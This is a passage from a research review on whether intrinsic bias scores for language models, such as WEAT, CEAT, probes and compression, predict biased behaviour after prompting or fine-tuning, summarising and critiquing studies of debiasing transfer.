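*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the early comparisons. It scored 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with CEAT and the log probability score. Both scores measured how strongly the models associated groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.

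They measured behaviour in two ways. For the Jigsaw and HateXplain datasets, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic comments and computed how often it flagged harmless comments that mention a given group. For BOLD, each model continued sentence openings taken from Wikipedia, and separate classifiers rated the continuations for toxicity and sentiment. The BOLD results cover only 12 models because the other seven are unsuited to writing continuations.

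Each measure gives one score per group. Cao and colleagues took the variance of these scores as the model's bias and correlated the variances across models:

| Behaviour | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log prob. | Race, CEAT | Race, log prob. | Religion, CEAT | Religion, log prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, false alarms | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| HateXplain, false alarms | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
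| BOLD, toxicity | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| BOLD, sentiment | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

Only a few of the positive correlations were statistically significant. The highest, 0.73, is hard to trust as a general result because Jigsaw and HateXplain both measure false alarms in toxicity detection, yet the same score for race had a correlation of 0.73 with one and −0.37 with the other. StereoSet scores were no better at predicting stereotyping in the BOLD continuations, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.10.

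Cao and colleagues attribute part of this to mismatched measures. CEAT measured pleasantness, while three of the four output measures concerned toxicity. They therefore recomputed CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words chosen from the Jigsaw comments. Of the nine correlations with toxicity measures, eight rose and one stayed the same. The largest rise was from 0.21 to 0.91, for gender and toxicity in BOLD. Even with matched words, the other eight ranged from 0.04 to 0.56, and many were not significant. The correlation with sentiment for race fell from 0.67 to −0.18.

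Other attempts to align the measures had less effect. StereoSet and BOLD cover different racial groups, and restricting both to the four they share raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08. Neither new correlation differs significantly from zero (p = 0.56 and 0.80).

The output measures are also noisy. When Cao and colleagues changed GPT-2's temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is, the share of continuations with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A correlation between representation scores and such a measure therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to the model's vectors.

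Using the variance also discards information about which groups score high or low. If three groups score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on one measure and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on another, the variance is the same, but a different group has the highest score. A high correlation between variances would show that more unequal vectors tend to occur with more unequal behaviour, but not that the same groups are at a disadvantage in both.

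### Five models and thirteen models

Delobelle and colleagues also compared whole models, but only five: three versions of BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and RoBERTa. They used five internal scores, including SEAT, the log probability score and CrowS-Pairs. The output measures were two scores based on WinoBias and one based on BiasInBios, a collection of online biographies. For BiasInBios, a fine-tuned model identifies people's occupations, and the score is the gap in recall between men and women.

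The correlations between the internal scores and BiasInBios ranged from −0.80 to 0.47. Delobelle and colleagues call the negative ones expected, because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. That reasoning is hard to follow. A higher SEAT score also normally means more bias, so a useful score should correlate positively with BiasInBios. Taken at face value, −0.80 means that models with more stereotyped vectors treated men and women more equally.

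Five models are probably too few to show whether the measures are related. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant, and none of the 15 between internal and output measures does. The paper's conclusion that there is "no tangible evidence" of a relationship is fair, but the data could not have revealed a moderate one. The paper also recommends including one version of WEAT because it seems to track some output bias, but five models provide little support for that advice. Its main advice is to avoid tests based on vectors and to measure fairness in finished systems.

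Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, compared 13 models and treated fairness as how well a model serves women and men as users, whereas WinoBias tests how a system handles sentences about them. They took fill-in-the-blank sentences that people of both genders had completed, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", and measured how well each model predicted the men's and the women's answers.

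One performance measure was precision, the share of sentences in which the model's top guess matches the human answer. The other was mean reciprocal rank, which also gives partial credit for lower guesses, with half a point if the right word is second, a third of a point if it is third, and so on. The internal scores were the log probability score and two versions of WEAT, all computed with the same 60 occupations.

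Cabello and colleagues report only the sign of each correlation, to keep the focus on its direction. The scores they publish for the 13 models give these coefficients:

| Internal score | Gap in precision | Gap in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability score | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT, vectors from the first four layers | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| WEAT, vectors from the last layer | −0.05 | −0.15 |

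Five of the six correlations are close to zero, which supports the paper's claim that the measures are uncorrelated. The exception, 0.61, would be statistically significant by the usual test for 13 models, although one such result among six could be due to chance. The gaps were also small, with the largest gap in precision at 1.63 percentage points, so sampling error in the human answers may account for much of the difference between models.

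The two versions of WEAT are also nearly uncorrelated with each other across the 13 models (−0.13). BERT's basic lower-case version scores 1.01 on one and 0.33 on the other, while the largest version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scores 0.46 and 0.95. Two scores that rank models so differently can't both be good predictors of the same gap. Delobelle and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.89 between the same two methods in their five models, which illustrates how unstable such small comparisons are.

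Cabello and colleagues argue that researchers had no reason to expect a correlation between representation scores and behaviour. In their thought experiment, a population consists of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Each group uses the name of one other group as an insult, and nobody uses the name of their own. Southerners, for example, use "northern" to mean "bad". A sentiment classifier trained on their sentences learns to treat "northern" as negative, which is a biased association. Removing the association doesn't help northerners, because they never use the word, and it makes the classifier less accurate on southerners' sentences.

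Debiasing a group's name helps that group as users only if its members use the name more than other people do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption and give several counterexamples. In one study of Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman. The argument is sound for their definition of fairness, but it is weaker for a hiring system, where the harm falls on the person the text describes, whoever wrote it.

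### Bias before and after prompting

The three early studies covered models that developers mostly adapt by fine-tuning. People usually adapt newer models by prompting, which means writing instructions without changing the weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple measured gender bias before and after prompting in four open models: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

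They used WinoBias sentences in both conditions. For the "intrinsic" score, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two occupations as its next words and counted the more probable one as its choice. For the prompted score, they asked a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun refers to and read the occupation from the model's answer. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the question, while "few-shot" prompts put solved examples, usually three, before it.

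The measure was the same in both conditions:

selection bias of an occupation = how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male − how often it chooses it when the pronoun is female

If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of sentences with "she", the selection bias for "carpenter" is 30 points. A negative value means the model links the occupation to women. A model's average bias is the mean of the absolute values over 40 occupations, so positive and negative values don't cancel out.

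The correlation between selection bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model. The researchers present this as a challenge to earlier findings that bias does not transfer from a pretrained model to its uses. But we can learn little about WEAT from this result, because their intrinsic score is a next-word probability and not a distance between vectors. A model generates its answers from such probabilities, so the study compares two ways of obtaining an answer from the same model.

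Using the same sentences and the same measure on both sides also makes a high correlation more likely. Sivakumar and colleagues chose this design because they suspected that mismatched measures had caused the earlier conflicting results. The design removes the mismatch, but it doesn't test whether a quick internal test can predict bias in a different task, which is a harder question.

The correlation is also calculated across occupations within each model, with five repetitions for each occupation. It shows that the model still links the same occupations to men after prompting, but not that a model with a lower score makes a fairer system. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half with zero-shot prompts, from 21.96% to 9.88%, but its pattern across occupations stayed almost the same, with the correlation still at 0.94.

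A correlation across occupations within each model does not show which of two models will be more biased after prompting. In a hypothetical example, Model A has an average bias of 40%, and prompting cuts the bias for every occupation to a quarter of its initial value, leaving an average of 10%. Model B has an average bias of 20%, and prompting cuts the bias for every occupation to three-quarters of its initial value, leaving an average of 15%. The correlation between bias before and after prompting is exactly 1 in both models, but a developer who picked Model B for its lower initial score would get the more biased system.

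The ranking of the four models changed with few-shot prompting. Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias before prompting, at 36.87%, but its average with few-shot prompts was 25.72%, below Falcon's 27.07% and Mistral's 29.15%. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average in both conditions. Four models are too few to estimate how well the ranking before prompting predicts the ranking after it.

The pattern persisted when the researchers put up to 100 solved examples in the prompt, even when all the examples went against stereotypes. They also compared Falcon and Mistral with the versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A developer who knows which occupations a model stereotypes before prompting therefore has a good idea of which ones to check afterwards.

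Some prompts broke the pattern. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B that all people in stereotypically female occupations were men and all people in stereotypically male occupations were women, the correlation became −0.62. The average bias was still 18.05%, because the model had partly replaced the usual stereotypes with their opposites. The correlation therefore does not indicate how fair or biased a model is, whether it is high, low or negative.

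### The BBQ results

Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison for other kinds of bias with a shortened version of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. BBQ tests a model's answers to questions, typically about which of two people from different groups did something bad. In the ambiguous version of a question, the accompanying text doesn't include the answer, so the right response is "unknown". In the other version, the text contains the answer, and the test is whether the model follows a stereotype instead.

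Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, give the scoring rule. The basic score is

2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The basic score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers are equally common. For ambiguous questions, the final score is the basic score multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 15 of the other 20. The basic score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The benchmark is still in use, and *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses its ambiguous questions in its experiments.

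The correlations before and after prompting were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status. The minimums were lower for religion (0.69), sexual orientation (0.47) and nationality (0.42). So even when the questions and measure are matched, the pattern doesn't always persist as strongly as it does for gender and occupations.

### Hidden states and outputs in 2026

In the closest recent counterpart to the early vector studies, Jeliński and colleagues compared a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it reads text, with its outputs. Their measure of bias shift falls when a group's representation moves towards negative sentences after fine-tuning, so it should fall as bias in the outputs rises. In fully fine-tuned versions of Llama, its correlation with the change in output bias was −0.84 on a benchmark of agreement with stereotypes, −0.68 on one of harmful responses and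 −0.62 on one of toxic text. The correlations were much weaker for Gemma, a smaller model from Google, ranging from −0.31 to −0.37.

Most of the versions in that experiment were blends of one harmful and one harmless copy, which could have made the relationship artificially smooth. So the researchers separately trained 21 more versions of Llama with different shares of harmful data. The correlation on the stereotype benchmark was −0.87, about the same as before, but the correlations on the other two benchmarks weakened to −0.58 and −0.38.

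For Llama, these correlations are more consistent than those in the 2022 and 2023 studies, where a strong result such as the 0.91 for toxicity was an exception. But they apply to a narrower task, since every version came from the same base model and the researchers had deliberately made many of them harmful. Among the separately trained versions, most of the change on the stereotype benchmark occurred between no harmful data and 10%. Jeliński and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a way to detect when fine-tuning has increased bias. They do not claim that it identifies which groups are affected or can certify a single model as fair. Part of the shift may also reflect a change in how often the model refuses to answer.

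Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, suggest a statistical reason why internal scores and behaviour might diverge. They trained probes on the hidden states of six open models to tell which group a text was about. On matched sentences that always name the group, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probes had a near-perfect AUC of about 1.0. On realistic text, where many sentences contain no sign of the group, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75.

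Texts that contain no clue to gender explain most of the drop. Suppose that 70% of texts contain no clue and that the probe is perfect on the rest. In a random pair with one text from each group, both lack a clue 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The probe has to guess on those pairs and ranks half of them wrongly, so the AUC can't exceed about 0.755, however well the model represents gender.

Internal tests mostly use sentences full of explicit group words, while deployed systems often process text with few of them. Hai and Li suggest this is one reason for the weak correlations in earlier work. They didn't measure any system's decisions, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It also concerns whether a probe can detect a group, not whether the model treats that group worse.

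### Associations obtained by prompting

Many current models are available only through a company's service, which gives outside researchers no access to their vectors. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, describe tests that avoid this problem by asking the model for associations directly. In one, by Bai and colleagues, the model must assign words such as "home" and "career" to either "Julia" or "Ben". Abramski and colleagues report that such tests predict biased behaviour better than tests on vectors.

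The 2026 study of Chilean surnames, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gives a less favourable result. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname. Surnames associated with the Chilean elite received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common surnames. The same models then rated candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name.

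The elite surnames brought almost no advantage. In five of the eight models, the effect on ratings was small enough to count as equivalent to zero under a preset limit, and the other three showed no consistent preference. Gemini had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its ratings hardly changed. The correlation between the association and the effect on ratings was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across the 80 pairings of a model with a surname pair.

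The study shows that a model can have a strong association and still treat candidates nearly equally, so a developer who rejected Gemini for this task because of its association score would have gained nothing in fairness. The low correlations don't show that associations never matter, however. Nearly every effect on the ratings was close to zero, which left little variation for any score to predict. The profiles also gave the models relevant evidence about each candidate, so a stereotype had less room to influence the answer than it does in an ambiguous WinoBias sentence.

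### Which disagreements come from design

The studies differ in what a single point in their correlations represents, and a high correlation would mean something different in each case:

| Study | One point represents | A strong correlation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Delobelle, Cabello and their colleagues | One language model | Models with higher internal scores behave less fairly |
| *Bias after Prompting* | One occupation in one model | Prompting preserves the pattern of stereotypes |
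| Jeliński and colleagues | One social group in one version of a model | Groups whose vectors shift more after fine-tuning also see larger changes in output bias |
| *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* | One model, or one surname pair in one model | Stronger associations go with more unequal ratings |

The near-perfect correlations in *Bias after Prompting* therefore don't contradict the weak ones from 2022 and 2023. The same models could produce both, as the invented Models A and B do. Caliskan and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 between occupation vectors and the share of women in each occupation was also within-model, because all the points came from one set of vectors. It couldn't show whether one set of vectors would make a fairer system than another.

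Correlations also seem to be higher when the two tests are more similar. *Bias after Prompting* used the same sentences and measure in both tests and found correlations of 0.94 or more for gender. Rajwal and colleagues compared bias in the reasoning that five models wrote out with bias in their answers to the same BBQ questions, and most of the correlations were below 0.6. The surname study used different tasks and found correlations of at most 0.20. All three studies compare outputs or output probabilities, so the difference between vectors and behaviour can't explain the decline. The studies also differ in their models and types of bias, so the pattern is only suggestive.

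Cao and colleagues provide a more direct test because they changed the word list while keeping the models and output measures the same. The rise from 0.21 to 0.91 shows that a mismatch can hide a strong relationship, but the gains elsewhere in their data were much smaller, so mismatch is not the whole explanation.

Jeliński and colleagues found that hidden states track output bias among versions of one model, while the early studies found no dependable relationship among models built by different organisations. The early studies used small samples, older models and often mismatched tests, so they can't rule out a moderate relationship. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare vector scores with matched output tests on several dozen independently built models, and none of these studies has done that for current models.

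## Experiments that remove bias before or after fine-tuning

Comparing finished models can show that two measures of bias rise together, but not that one causes the other. To show causation, researchers need to change the bias at one stage of a model's training and measure the effect at another. Developers first pretrain language models such as BERT and RoBERTa on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune them, usually with a small classifier on top. Researchers often call bias in the pretrained model "upstream" and bias in the finished system "downstream".

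### Debiasing on an earlier task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) report in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the benefits of debiasing can survive fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task, using training methods that reduce bias. They then discarded the classifier, kept the rest of the model and fine-tuned it on a second task without debiasing.

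One of their methods penalises a hate speech detector when deleting a word such as "Muslim" changes its prediction. The other trains a second classifier to predict gender or dialect from the model's vectors, while the model learns to make that classifier fail.

Their largest test of hate speech detection used 77,000 template sentences that mention social groups. For each group, they measured how much the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the detector flags) differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The two datasets contain posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

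| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no debiasing | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with debiasing | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with debiasing | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, whether or not it included debiasing. The further drop from debiasing (1.8 points for Gab and 1.4 for Stormfront) is small compared with the variation between training runs. A test on harmless sentences from the *New York Times* gives stronger evidence that debiasing helps. Debiasing on the earlier task raised the share of these sentences that the detector did not flag from 67% to 75% for Gab and from 77% to 81% for Stormfront.

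The results for gender were weaker. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only for coreference resolution, it had a gap of 8.0 points on WinoBias. Training it first to identify occupations widened the gap to 10.5 points, and debiasing during that first task narrowed it only to 9.3. When they tried to reduce three kinds of bias at once, the gap was 4.9 points, but only one of six training runs produced a usable coreference system.

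If the benefit were stored in the vectors, freezing the model during the second round should preserve it. Freezing helped when the final task was Gab. With Stormfront, it cut accuracy on the newspaper sentences from 81% to 65%. In a third experiment, freezing increased bias against African-American English. The researchers suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple, misleading clues.

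This study shows that a fairer starting model can sometimes lead to a fairer system. It doesn't show that a bias test on embeddings could identify such a model, because the researchers debiased the starting model's decisions on a related task and never computed an association score.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

The occupation task in that study comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), and most of the later experiments use it too. The researchers collected biographies by searching a large archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". The dataset, which Prost and colleagues also used, covers 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The researchers remove the opening sentence of each biography, and a classifier has to identify the occupation from the rest. The pronouns indicate the person's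 gender.

The usual measure is the gap in recall, which here is women's recall minus men's in each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. If 150 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's program recognises 50% of the women and 70% of the men as surgeons, it finds 75 women and 595 men. Women make up 15% of the surgeons but only 11% of those the recruiter sees.

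They found this pattern with three kinds of classifier. The correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its share of women was 0.86 for a classifier that used averaged fastText vectors, 0.82 for a neural network that took fastText vectors as input, and 0.85 for a classifier that recorded only which words each biography contained. The last classifier used no word vectors, so the biographies and their labels were enough to produce the pattern.

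Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the gaps, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74, because the rest of the text contains other clues to gender.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining become harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies, with pronouns removed, and trained it to detect toxic comments using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

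For the biographies, upstream bias was the log probability score for each occupation, and downstream bias was recall for women divided by recall for men. For the comments, upstream bias was how negative the model's completions were for sentences about each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Downstream bias was how often the fine-tuned model flagged harmless comments containing each term.

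Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced all the model's weights with random numbers, added random noise to its word embeddings, or applied Sent-Debias, which adapts the 2016 debiasing method to language models. None of these changed the downstream pattern for occupations much. With random weights, the upstream scores were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (−0.08), but after fine-tuning, the model's bias across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary model's. With Sent-Debias at 50 times its normal strength, the correlation was 0.96. At every strength of Sent-Debias, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

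The random-weight result is the most informative. That model was trained only on the biographies, so it must have learned the bias from them.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much of the downstream bias the fine-tuning data explained. They started with upstream bias alone, then added a measure of bias in the data. For the biographies, this measure was the share of women in each occupation, and for the comments, it was how often comments mentioning each term were toxic. R² is the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, from 0 to 1.

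| Task | R² with upstream bias | R² with fine-tuning data added |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Toxic comments | 0.073 | 0.292 |

The fine-tuning data therefore explained far more of the variation in downstream bias than the upstream score did. But they left half of the variation between occupations and about 70% of the variation between identity terms unexplained, so the researchers' summary that the data explain most of the variation is too strong.

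The upstream figures are also probably too low, because the regressions use a separate score for each sentence template, such as "She is a nurse" and "She works as a nurse", and scores from single templates are noisy. With one score per occupation or identity term, the correlation between upstream and downstream bias was 0.43 for occupations (R² of about 0.18) and 0.59 for comments (R² of about 0.35).

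Adding the fine-tuning data to the regression also changes the upstream effect differently in the two tasks. For occupations, the effect changes sign, from 0.043 to −0.068, which suggests that the original correlation arose because the same stereotypes occur in both sets of text. For toxic comments, it barely changes, from 0.569 to 0.568, so upstream bias seems to be connected to downstream bias in a way that the fine-tuning data don't explain.

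Changing a factor that explains variation in downstream bias does not necessarily change the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of downstream bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the bias before and after balancing. They point out that the share of women is only a rough indicator of the stereotypes in the biographies.

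For the toxic comments, they removed every comment that mentioned an identity term. The pattern of bias remained in the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93, but disappeared in the model with random weights (0.09). Pretrained RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. So pretraining can introduce bias that the task data lack, which is direct evidence for the transfer hypothesis. But with ordinary task data, the random-weight model also learned much of the usual pattern, so either source could produce bias without the other.

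Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and got similar results. They also found a more effective way to change the biographies. They searched BERT's vectors for common words close to "he" or "she", checked the results by hand and deleted the top 75 from the training text. Bias in the pretrained model then fell for every occupation. Similarity between vectors helped them find gender clues in the task data, which is different from predicting how biased a system will be.

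### Bias that returns during fine-tuning

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested more models and more debiasing methods. They debiased each of seven models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT) in three ways, giving 28 models including the originals. One method removes gender from the vectors in every layer. Another continues training on text with the genders swapped. The third continues training while randomly switching off more of the model's internal connections than usual, to discourage the model from relying on stereotyped associations.

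They measured upstream bias with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, a related score that also compares sentence probabilities. The downstream tasks were identifying occupations in Bias in Bios, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the similarity task, a fair system should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". In the inference task, it should label "The accountant ate a bagel" as neither implying nor contradicting "The man ate a bagel".

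Debiasing generally lowered all three upstream bias scores. But after fine-tuning, bias fell only on the similarity task and tended to rise on the other two. With one version of BERT, removing gender from the vectors improved every upstream score and worsened every downstream one.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between tasks. The similarity task had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for occupations and 393,000 for inference, so fine-tuning changed the model less. Its text was also the most balanced by gender, with 1.6 masculine words for every feminine one, compared with 1.7 and 2.5 in the other two. Because the smallest dataset was also the most balanced, results from these three tasks aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

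To see when the bias returned, Kaneko and colleagues tested two of the models after every 500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias increased during training in both the debiased and original versions. The model could learn this bias from the text or from the labels. For example, the pair "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" is harmless by itself, but if it is labeled to show that the first sentence implies the second, the model learns that nurses are women.

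They also measured how well the upstream scores predicted downstream bias across the 28 models, using Kendall's τ. This statistic considers every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs that two measures rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. A τ of 0.53 means that the measures agree on about 76% of pairs. The table gives τ for upstream scores from before and after fine-tuning:

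| Downstream task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 values are statistically significant, and two of those three are for StereoSet and the similarity task. Measuring the score after fine-tuning didn't help much, even though the model had been trained on the task data by then. The 28 models are versions of only seven, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 separate models would.

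On gender, where the studies overlap, Kaneko and colleagues and the earlier transfer study both found that debiasing the starting model was unreliable. Kaneko and colleagues present their results as contradicting the earlier study, which they describe as limited to one model and two gender datasets. This is not quite fair, because the earlier study also covered four datasets on hate speech and toxicity and claimed only that some of the benefit of debiasing survived.

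Upstream scores can also conflict on whether a method has worked. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied several debiasing methods to large versions of BERT and ALBERT. In BERT, Context-debias, which makes the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words, greatly improved the score on the association test but worsened the log probability score. Sent-Debias did the reverse. A classifier could still recover gender from the altered vectors, as Gonen and Goldberg had found for static ones. No method consistently reduced bias in the finished systems.

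Tokpo and colleagues also criticise how Steed and colleagues tested Sent-Debias. Sent-Debias alters a model's output vectors but not its inner layers, so it can lower the log probability score by changing the vectors for "he" and "she" without changing the stereotypes about occupations. This criticism weakens the evidence from Sent-Debias, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random weights.

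### Debiasing the task and probing the vectors

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reversed the design by debiasing the fine-tuning data, measuring the finished system's bias and then examining its internal vectors. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later related model, on occupation prediction and coreference resolution.

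They measured the vectors with CEAT, the version of WEAT for contextual embeddings, and with a measure they call compression, which captures how easily a probe can learn to predict gender from the vectors. A probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of this, because a probe with enough examples may memorise them.

Compression treats the task as sending a list of genders in as few bits as possible. The probe trains on a small part of the data, predicts the next part, adds that part to its training data and continues. Each prediction costs log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct gender. A coin-flip guess costs 1 bit, while a correct prediction made with 90% confidence costs only 0.15. Then

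compression = bits needed when guessing / bits needed with the probe

If encoding the gender labels of 1,000 biographies takes 1,000 bits by guessing and 250 bits with the probe, the compression is 4. A higher value means gender is easier to extract, and a value near 1 means the probe extracted almost no information about gender.

For occupations, Orgad and colleagues compared the original data with three debiased versions. In two of them, they balanced men and women in each occupation, either by repeating biographies or by discarding them. In the third, they removed names and gendered words. The measure of system bias in this table is the correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its share of women. The last column shows the results after they froze the model and trained a new classifier on the original, biased data.

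| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | System bias | Bias with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies mostly changed the classifier rather than the vectors. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression hardly fell, and the correlation rose back to 0.70 with a new classifier. In a further experiment, the researchers froze RoBERTa from the start and trained only the classifier on the reduced data. The correlation was 0.15, even though the vectors had not changed.

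This is the best evidence that testing the vectors can add something to testing the outputs. The system trained on the reduced data would have passed an output test, and rightly so for that task. But compression revealed a risk for any other team that planned to reuse the model with a new classifier, which the output test would not have shown.

Compression was less useful for judging the system as it stood. Training on scrubbed data produced by far the lowest compression, but that system's bias was 0.70, more than twice that of the system trained on reduced data. A developer who chose by compression would therefore have picked the more biased system by this measure of bias. Other measures gave different rankings. On "sufficiency", which compares the true occupations of men and women who get the same prediction, the scrubbed model did best after retraining, and the reduced-data model stayed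 far less biased than the original.

(Steed and colleagues had found that balancing the biographies made almost no difference. They had already removed the pronouns, while Orgad and colleagues left them in, so the classifier in the later study had an obvious gender cue that it could learn to ignore.)

Across all the training runs, compression predicted system bias better than CEAT did, though for occupations only after retraining. The table gives R²:

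| Measure of system bias | Compression, before / after new classifier | CEAT, before / after new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, WinoBias F1 gap | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Occupations, correlation of gaps with share of women | 0.05 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Occupations, total recall gap | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.04 |

The coreference correlation is strong, but most of it comes from the difference between two groups of models. Two of the four training sets included copies of the text with the genders swapped. Models trained on those two had compression of about 1.5 and WinoBias gaps of about 2.4 points, while models trained on the other two had compression of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points.

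Orgad and colleagues suggest two reasons why compression did better than CEAT. First, they computed compression on the same texts they used to test the system. Second, compression isolates gender, while CEAT depends on words such as "lady" and "Sarah", which also carry information about class and culture. A classifier can also use gender information even if the vectors contain no stereotype, as in the hiring example, where skill and gender were unrelated.

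Compression does not measure stereotyping. RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12, presumably because pronouns in the text indicate gender even when the model is untrained.

### Balancing the probabilities of answers

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025, revised August 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that debiasing before fine-tuning can help. The researchers asked three open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They measured upstream bias as the difference between the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men", after scaling the two to add up to 1. This measure doesn't use distances between vectors, so the study can't show whether WEAT or CEAT would predict bias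 in the fine-tuned models.

Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), retrains the whole model to minimise

total = −λ₁ × unlearn + λ₂ × learn + λ₃ × gap + λ₄ × drift

The "unlearn" term lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, and the "learn" term raises that of the counter-stereotyped one. The gap term is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and the drift term penalises changes in how the model responds to neutral questions. The λs set the weight of each term. Without the gap term, Gemma and Phi gave the counter-stereotyped answer a probability of at least 99%. With the gap term, the average gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

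The researchers then used the models for three standard prediction tasks: whether a person in Utah has a job, whether an adult earns more than $50,000, and whether a German borrower is a good credit risk. They turned each record into text. In one set-up, they froze the language model and trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, on its vectors. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

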